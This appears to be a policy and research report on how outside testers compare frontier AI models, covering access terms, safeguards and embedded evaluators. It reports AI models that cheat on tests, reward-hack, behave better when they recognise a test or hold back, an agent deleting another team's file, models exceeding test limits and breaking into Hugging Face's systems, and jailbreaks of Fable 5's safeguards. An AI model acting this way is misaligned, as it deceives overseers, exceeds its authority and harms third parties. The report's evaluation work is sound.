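With only 25 scenarios, the order of the first few models is uncertain, but the gap between 1% and 50% is clear. Subtracting these percentages from the models' benchmark scores would be a mistake, because Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using. That is bad behaviour, but it would not help a model on a mathematics test.

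Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. A low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios therefore doesn't guarantee honest scores elsewhere, and testers still have to check each new test.

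### Recognition of the test

Models sometimes write that they are being tested. While GPT-5.2 worked on a SWE-Bench Verified problem, its reasoning included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR didn't report how often this happened, so we can't tell from this whether the model recognised tests more often than GPT-5.5 had. Counting such remarks would give only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, just as the models AISI tested often cheated without mentioning it.

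A model that recognises it is being tested may aim at whatever the scoring program rewards, as GPT-5.2 apparently did, and so score higher than it would on a real job. It could also hold back and score below its true ability. Holding back can explain a new version's higher score only if the old version held back more. Holding back is a bigger worry when a new version shows suspiciously little improvement in a dangerous skill.

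Tests of behaviour are likely to err in one direction, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. For example, if a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary runs but never in runs it recognises as tests, and it recognises 20% of test runs, testers will measure a rate of 8%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 60% of test runs, they will measure 4%, and misbehaviour will appear to have halved even though its rate in ordinary use is unchanged.

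METR raised this concern about the successors of GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model cheated fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios is low enough to raise that possibility. Better training is also a good explanation, and a cheating rate alone can't show whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better.

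The obvious experiment is to give each version matched tasks, some that look like tests and some that look like everyday work, and compare its behaviour on the two sets. A large difference would be evidence that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recognised both sets as tests, or neither.

### What a tester can rule out with public access

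Differences in elicitation are the easiest explanation to rule out. Anyone who can still use both versions can run each with the old and new setups, over a range of token budgets, and publish all the scores. The main obstacle is that system-level safeguards may block the newer model on hacking and biology tests, and ordinary customers, unlike CAISI, can't have these safeguards turned off.

Public access is also enough to test for contamination, since a tester needs only new questions and both models. Searching the training data would be a more direct test, but only the developer can do that. The questions stay new only if the developer promises not to train on them or the tester runs the model's weights privately.

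Cheating is harder to rule out. A tester who runs the scaffold can record every command a model gives and read the transcripts, as AISI does. The tester can also fix any loopholes they find and run both versions again. These checks can rule out only the kinds of cheating the tester thought to look for, and the developer may show customers only part of the model's reasoning.

Testers with public access can show that a model acts differently when a task looks like a test, but if it acts the same, they can't rule out that it recognised it was being tested. Such recognition matters less than the other three explanations for a rise in an ordinary ability score, but it is the hardest explanation for an outside tester to exclude when the rate of cheating or other misbehaviour falls.

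## What restricted access keeps testers from measuring

Outsiders can check a model's score only if they can use the model. From 7 April to 9 June 2026, only organisations and testers that Anthropic had chosen could use its Mythos models.

### Project Glasswing and the case for staged release

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or protect important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

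Supporters argue, first, that defenders need time. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, but an attacker can exploit a flaw at once, while a defender has to write a fix and get people to install it. Letting defenders use the model first gives them what Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls "a head start". One of the flaws Anthropic described in April was 27 years old and affected OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. OpenBSD's developers had fixed it before the announcement. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations. Microsoft, one of the partners, told SecurityBrief that access allowed it to "identify and mitigate risk early".

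The second argument is that a developer cannot know in advance everything a model can do. If early users discover a harmful ability, it is better for a few dozen organisations to have the model than millions of people. The developer can still add safeguards or withdraw access. Anthropic used the period of restricted access to build filters for a public version, and planned to try them first on a less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were good enough.

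The head start was real, but it is hard to say how much it helped. In the same month, OpenAI gave everyone access to GPT-5.5, which matched the first Mythos checkpoint on some hacking tests. The figure of 10,000 also includes flaws that partners found, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it.

### Unchecked claims and the invited testers' answer

The main objection to restricted access is that outsiders have to take the developer's word. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, but outsiders could examine only the few whose details it had published. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document that changes if the document is altered. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it had written them by April, but the hash doesn't show that a flaw is serious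 or that the total is right.

A developer's comparison can also be wrong by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report it published with Mythos 5, describes an internal test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic discovered that earlier runs had used whatever type of processor was available, which affected the timings. When it repeated the test on one type, Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from 42-fold to 61-fold. Mythos 5 achieved 70-fold. Compared with the old published figure, that would have looked like a 64% improvement over Mythos Preview, when the corrected improvement was 14%. Anthropic disclosed the error, but an outsider would have had little chance of finding it because the test is internal.

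Invited testers can check a developer's claims, as CAISI did with ExploitBench, the browser-attack test. In Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview earned about 62% of the available points and GPT-5.5 about 28%. CAISI later recorded 57% and 41%, confirming that Mythos Preview was ahead, but by only about half as much. Safeguards may explain much of the difference. CAISI turned off GPT-5.5's filters, whereas Anthropic generally takes rivals' scores from published results. Anthropic also warns that its ExploitBench figures may not be comparable with scores from models as the public uses them.

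This is a good reply when someone had the access and time to test a claim. However, CAISI's result appeared three months after Anthropic's announcement. The tests CAISI and AISI published also did not cover Anthropic's most striking claim, that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

### Two studies of testers' access

In January 2026, before these events, two groups studied the terms on which outsiders test models. Charnock and colleagues distinguished three things that people often group together as "access": what a tester can do with the model, what the developer tells the tester about it, and how long the tester has. They proposed three levels of access, which they think correspond to three standards in the EU's code of practice.

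| Level | Use of the model | Information from the developer | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | "More innovative" processes |

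Testers reportedly often get only black-box access, little information (much of which they cannot verify), and days rather than weeks to test. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues based their account of current practice on public evaluation reports, existing standards and recommendations, and sorted the methods into levels using earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not count how many testers receive each kind of access. Their examples show that leading companies have had short testing periods, but not how common these were. Their match with the EU code is also an interpretation, because the code does not define its three standards in detail.

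Brundage and colleagues explain that such a count would be difficult because developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They compare AI testing with auditing in other industries and propose four "assurance levels" for how far a reader can trust an audit. They put the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say nobody can do this yet.

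The two papers agree that access is too limited, but they share two authors, so they are not fully independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access terms. Neither fact makes the findings wrong, and later tests of the Mythos models gave concrete examples of the problems the papers describe.

### How the terms affect a result

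Who is allowed to test a model affects how much testing it gets. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that an outside competition had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. (A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, and a universal one works for most or all forbidden tasks.) The result is encouraging, but according to the system card, people spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. That public competition received about 100,000 attempts, while a private competition on Fable 5 itself, open only to people Anthropic had verified, received 2,000.

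Invited testers may also receive a checkpoint that differs from the final model. AISI tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 and found them about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. On AISI's simulated industrial network, however, they never completed an attack that Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts. In Anthropic's own tests, the final version of Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview. Later training, different tests or luck could explain the disagreement, and the published results aren't enough to tell which. Longer tests can make this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal during a 20-day test, so the testers may describe a version that nobody will use.

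Too little time also causes errors, because evaluators mostly have to use tools they already have and can't build new tests or rerun failed ones. When AISI tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards, its staff had a jailbreak within hours that got the model to answer single questions about attacking computers. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, so a report written after the first few hours would have described a much smaller weakness. When Anthropic released the model, they still could not reliably get it to complete long attacks, but they were continuing to try.

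Safeguards can hide nearly all of an ability. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Fable 5 with its cyber filters on, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Such a test measures the filters, so testers learn almost nothing about the model from it. Removing the filters may not be enough, because the model has also learned to refuse. Anthropic used a helpful-only version for some of its biology tests, but even this version sometimes considered refusing or holding back. Anthropic thinks the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

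A tester who can read the model's written reasoning can better distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real lack of ability. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning contained more jargon and was harder to interpret than earlier models' reasoning. The model also sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Access to the reasoning therefore helps a tester explain a surprising result, but the absence of a thought from the reasoning is only weak evidence that it played no part.

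Grey-box access can make some measurements more precise. Suppose a model has a 70% probability of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. A black-box tester who asks 20 times will get an estimate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can read the 70% directly. Seeing the probabilities doesn't help much with long tasks, where the model chooses thousands of tokens and no single probability corresponds to success.

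Background information matters most when a test's tasks are too easy to find the limits of a model's abilities. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, so METR could not use the tasks to find its limits. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, but relied partly on "a small amount of additional evidence" from Anthropic that readers cannot see. METR said it would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment.

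Even a published score can be misleading without such information. In June, Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that different companies' scores on Irregular's hacking test, CyScenarioBench, were comparable. By November, each company's scores came from different tasks, according to a footnote on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The page gives 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the gap may reflect differences between the tasks as much as differences between the models. The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra's lead over Mythos 5 on this benchmark.

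Finally, the terms of access affect what readers learn. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use non-public information. One outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, tested Fable 5 with harmful single-turn cyber requests, using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the requests. AISI wrote its own jailbreak and succeeded within hours. To its credit, Anthropic published both results. If it had published only the first, readers would have thought the safeguards much stronger than they were.

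### What people without access could learn

Epoch AI assessed Mythos Preview's cyber abilities using evidence that others had published. It had to read some AISI and XBOW scores off charts, and XBOW did not confirm further details. Epoch AI also had to leave out Mythos Preview's three successes on AISI's industrial network, because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed.

Outsiders can still test how much such gaps matter. For example, one benchmark's creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws it includes could lead to a full attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the highest possible score. It then tried other values, and any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results, so its conclusion that Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in building attacks doesn't depend on the 65% estimate.

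No good benchmark existed for finding flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits the arrival of Mythos Preview, but Project Glasswing also brought up to $100 million of free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. To tell which explanation is right, a tester would have to run both models on the same code with the same budget, which only someone with access to Mythos Preview could do.

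Partners' reports provide limited evidence. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud division said the model was better than earlier ones. Palo Alto Networks reported that AI had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but this claim covered several leading models, including OpenAI's, so it is weak evidence about Mythos Preview in particular. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks noted that the model could combine minor flaws into a serious attack.

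These partners' observations are valuable because they know their own software well, but Anthropic gave them free use of the model, and most did not publish a controlled comparison with an older one. The lead maintainer of curl was the least impressed and saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

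Testers can also try to reproduce a restricted model's findings with public models, as AISLE did with small open models. If a public model can find a flaw from scratch, Mythos is not needed to find it, but AISLE's models only recognised flaws that were already known. A failure to reproduce a finding would also prove little, since a better scaffold or a bigger budget might have changed the result.

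The statistician who writes as abstatisticalconsulting, in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, tried to forecast a measurement that METR had not yet published. Anthropic had released a chart of its models' scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, but not the numbers. The statistician read the numbers off the chart and compared them with the time horizons METR had already measured for some of the models. The relationship was close to

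log h = a + bC

where h is the time horizon, C is the index score, and a and b are constants that the fit determines. The line explained more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% time horizon. Extending it gave Mythos Preview a horizon of 40.3 hours and Opus 4.7 a horizon of 18.8 hours.

METR's tasks could not confirm the 40-hour forecast for Mythos Preview, because the longest takes a person about 30 hours and very few take more than 16. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for the model, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. That interval includes the 40-hour forecast but also the forecast for the weaker Opus 4.7, so it barely tests the method. The statistician also forecast that Mythos Preview would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 5.5 hours, a length METR's tasks could measure.

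The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rise with each generation of models and a line through them will usually fit well. A good fit to past models also doesn't guarantee that the line continues. The forecast depends on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic based the scale of its first chart on the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mistake it corrected in the next chart. The forecast was a sensible use of limited evidence, but it extended Anthropic's own measurements and did not check them independently.

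### Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms, the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5 has additional classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or building rival AI models. When they flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 went first to Glasswing partners, without the cyber classifiers. Anthropic also planned a second configuration of Mythos 5 for some biologists, with the cyber classifiers but without the biology and chemistry ones.

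Anthropic said that more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions never switched to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions the model performed as well as Mythos 5. Its published scores mostly support this.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixes to real software) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
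| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Firefox 147 (building browser attacks) | 88.4% | Not reported | 8.8% |

On the first three tests, outsiders who test Fable 5 learn almost exactly what Mythos 5 can do. Terminal-Bench is less clear, because Fable 5 scores 3.7 points lower there. Anthropic attributes such gaps to the safeguards, which pass flagged tasks to Opus 4.8. But if Opus 4.8 did as well on flagged tasks as on the rest, it would have had to take over about 70% of all tasks to lower the score that much. More likely, the classifiers flagged tasks on which Opus 4.8 does unusually badly, or the change of model disrupted the work. Chance may also have contributed.

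Fable 5 would be a poor guide to how Mythos 5 performs on the Firefox test. Anthropic reported no hacking scores for Fable 5, because the classifiers flagged its hacking tests so consistently that it performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A tester who used the public model would therefore expect a success rate of around 9%, while the same weights without safeguards achieve 88%. A test of Mythos 5 shows what someone could do with Fable 5 if its safeguards failed completely, but finding out how likely that is requires separate tests of the safeguards.

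The 95% figure also describes ordinary users, and a benchmark may contain a much higher share of sensitive questions. In an invented example, a test has 100 questions and the classifiers flag 20. Mythos 5 answers 90% of all the questions correctly. Fable 5, which has the same weights, does equally well on the 80 it is allowed to answer, which gives it 72 points. If Opus 4.8 answers the other 20 and gets 70% of them right, the total is 86. But Anthropic's API, which most testers use, blocks flagged requests by default, so the score there stays at 72. The API reports why it blocked a request, so testers can count the flagged questions and publish the score with and without them.

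At launch, Anthropic modified Fable 5's capabilities as it ran to try to prevent people from using it to develop rival models. Testers would have found it hard to tell the effects of this safeguard from ordinary mistakes. Within days, Anthropic replaced it with a switch to an Opus model, and testers can count those switches.

Readers of a results table can easily miss which form of a model earned a score. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 lists a CyScenarioBench score of 76.3% in that model's column, but a small label shows that the score belongs to Mythos 5.2. Customers cannot get that performance from Fable 5.2, which in most applications passes flagged hacking questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. The page gives both forms' scores on only one test, a set of scientific research tasks, and they are nearly equal, at 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

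Fable 5 came too late to settle the argument about Mythos Preview, a different model that Anthropic never planned to release to everyone. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or slightly stronger in most cases, so public tests of Fable 5 make Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's general abilities more believable. These tests don't support the claims about hacking, because Fable 5's safeguards intervene on hacking tasks.

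### Restricted access at OpenAI

OpenAI has relied more on restricting what particular users can do than on keeping a whole model private. Its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) lists "trusted access", which lets approved users do more sensitive work, as one safeguard alongside monitoring and training the model to refuse. OpenAI argued that its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks on well-defended targets, which favoured giving these abilities to defenders.

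Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. In October 2026 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing's members into it. Security professionals can apply to the program for one of three levels of access. Both companies now offer a public model with safeguards and give approved users more access. Outsiders can therefore compare most abilities as soon as a model is released, but they still need permission to measure hacking ability with the safeguards off.

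Even after a public release, testers may not all be testing the same model. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol went to ChatGPT users, while Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI ran its August hacking tests on a near-final checkpoint. It said it added no training meant to improve hacking between that checkpoint and the released model, but outsiders cannot verify this.

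Public access also doesn't let outsiders repeat the developer's private tests. OpenAI reported that the August checkpoint passed 10 of 12 simulated attacks, while the older GPT-5.5 had passed 12 of 13. The apparent decline is small, and a single changed result could easily be luck. A model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so one with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time. The number of successes in each set of 16 would be much more informative, but OpenAI published only passes and failures.

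## Who decides which outsiders may test

Until the summer of 2026, a developer with an unreleased model mostly chose its own testers. The US government then began to influence which testers got access first, and in September several companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. The EU's code of practice requires developers to use external evaluators unless a new model is no riskier than an old one.

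### The interruption in AISI's comparisons

To add each new model to its comparisons of hacking ability, AISI needs a version without the cyber safeguards that apply to customers. It also needs access before launch if its results are to influence the release. Anthropic gave AISI Mythos Preview in the spring and early checkpoints of Mythos 5 later.

An American executive order had meanwhile called for companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating such models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details, so the public could not tell how long American testers would keep a model or whether foreign testers would have to wait. At first the framework had no visible effect on AISI.

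The next day AISI disclosed the incident that led it to pause its highest-risk cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that AISI had left the internet connected, as it normally did, and that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs. The pause, rather than any developer's unwillingness to share a model, therefore explains part of any gap in AISI's cyber results that autumn.

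At the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that only American organisations vetted the model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, which leaves it unclear who made the decision. Over the summer, the administration had banned exports of the previous generation after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass its guardrails. It later restored access, but a company that had been through such a ban might hold a model back without being asked.

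AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week, so it could add a model to its OpenAI series, but its Anthropic series stopped at Mythos 5. As a result, it could no longer tell which company's newest model was better at hacking.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy may also explain why Mythos 5.1 went only to American testers. AISI did test Astra, but that would still fit the policy if American testers had finished with the model first.

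The request delayed AISI, but after the launch AISI could still use the new models as any customer would and compare them with older ones on ordinary tasks, though not on hacking.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but added that a country dependent on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

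AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before OpenAI launched the model, is the best evidence that the reversal was real. AISI's published results for Anthropic's models have recovered less. AISI's comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro still used Mythos 5, although Anthropic had reached Mythos 5.2 by November.

Anthropic could still help AISI fill this gap by sharing the later versions. If AISI gets only Mythos 5.2, it can measure the total change since Mythos 5 but not how much of it came with 5.1. At the pace AISI has estimated, cyber ability could double in the five months from June to November.

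### CAISSI and the White House

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office made the September request, also had a role in running CAISSI, the American testing centre. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited him and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, to help manage it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, adds that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official said the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

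In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a weak institution. The government fired one director within days of hiring them in April, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISSI's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money.

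CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, which is the more immediate loss for anyone comparing models. In August, Congress began asking why. CAISI's July report let readers check a developer's figures for ExploitBench, but they can't make such checks without published results. If a rule required American officials to test first, the public would therefore get no independent results until a second tester received the model, and in September the second tester had to wait for it.

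### The European duty and its exception

Under their own policies, developers largely control the use of outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external testing "as appropriate", and that OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". Most of the paper's contributors work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, and Jacob Charnock also led the January study of access levels.

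The EU's code of practice is stricter. Developers sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", though each developer still picks its evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

The version of the code published by the European Commission in July 2025 has two exceptions. A developer that searches early for a qualified evaluator and finds none can go ahead without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty. A developer also doesn't need an external evaluator for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, typically an earlier one whose risks it has already assessed in full.

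To use the second exception, the developer must run quick benchmarks relevant to the risk and find that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the old one. It must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no change in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk. The developer is therefore the first to judge how the two models compare, which is a legal question as well as a scientific one.

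Whether one model appears more capable than another can depend heavily on the benchmark. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench but not on GPQA Diamond, a science test. A science test would be a poor way to judge hacking risk, but even a hacking benchmark can be too easy to show a difference between models.

A test can also be too short. Suppose two models each score 90% on a test of 198 questions. The measured gap is zero, but its standard error is about 3 points, so the newer model could easily be 5 points better. A shorter test makes such a difference harder to detect and the exception easier for a developer to claim.

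The condition about known changes closes part of this loophole. Anthropic, for example, knew from its own tests that Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than earlier models, so it could not have relied on a science quiz. But the condition works only if the developer has run a test that reveals the change. An outside comparison would be more convincing, but the exception is meant to make one unnecessary.

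### Why evaluators want to work inside companies

Most outside tests so far have used a nearly finished model, and Apollo Research argues that this is too late. In its main example, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, well before there was a final checkpoint to test.

Apollo gives three more general reasons. A model with harmful goals could act inside the company long before release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't inspect by sending questions to a model. Finally, models may recognise when they are being tested. Apollo would benefit from the deeper access it is asking for, but the Hugging Face incident is good evidence for the first two reasons. Tests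 of the final checkpoint are still necessary, because an early checkpoint may differ a good deal from the model customers use.

METR had already tried parts of this approach. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and explained how their staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company rather than a particular release, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than at each launch.

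In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. During the summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Even on site, the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

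### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then tried to define what such promises should mean. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks companies to give evaluators the same access as senior employees who assess the same risks, including private conversations with staff. It says that evaluators should control what they write and that no payment should depend on their findings. Companies could remove sensitive information from a report for a limited time, but they should not retaliate against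 an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion. The letter also calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, so that readers can learn where the evaluators disagree.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. They centre on the safety case, a structured argument that a company is managing an activity's risks adequately. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains that a safety case consists of specific claims that evidence can test. OpenAI wanted outsiders to check those claims and attack its safeguards. The company would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

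### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). A later White House list has SpaceX in place of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

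The accord set no dates, but in early December the six companies agreed to several, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

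The accord's auditors also have a different job from AISI's. They check whether a company's controls work, which need not involve giving a new model and its predecessor the same test. A company could therefore pass without any outsider having measured how much its latest model had improved. Each company also hires its own auditor, whereas researchers proposed in 2021 that a neutral board decide who gets access.

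### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. They have different tasks:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.
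- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

METR's task could add the most to comparisons between versions, because METR will be able to sample checkpoints from within the training run and so may be able to tell when a behaviour appeared. A tester with only two released models can see that the second behaves differently, but not when in training the change occurred.

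The fullest public accounts of the terms come from the evaluators. The table compares the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* with the design that GovAI's researchers recommend. Some of Apollo's terms come from statements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

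| | Design by Charnock and colleagues | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of employees who do similar work | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Duration | Continuous | Four months | Six weeks |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least every quarter | Two | One, with no results on internal-only models |
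| Grounds for redaction | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Anthropic pledged an ongoing arrangement, whereas both of these pilots have an end date. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

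The restrictions on publication could most harm comparisons between models. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If that model is more deceptive than the released one, Transluce can report this to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report, but not to the public, who will learn only about models that are already in use. The right to request redaction of "other non-public information" is also very broad, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

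Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is a protection because readers will at least know that something is missing.

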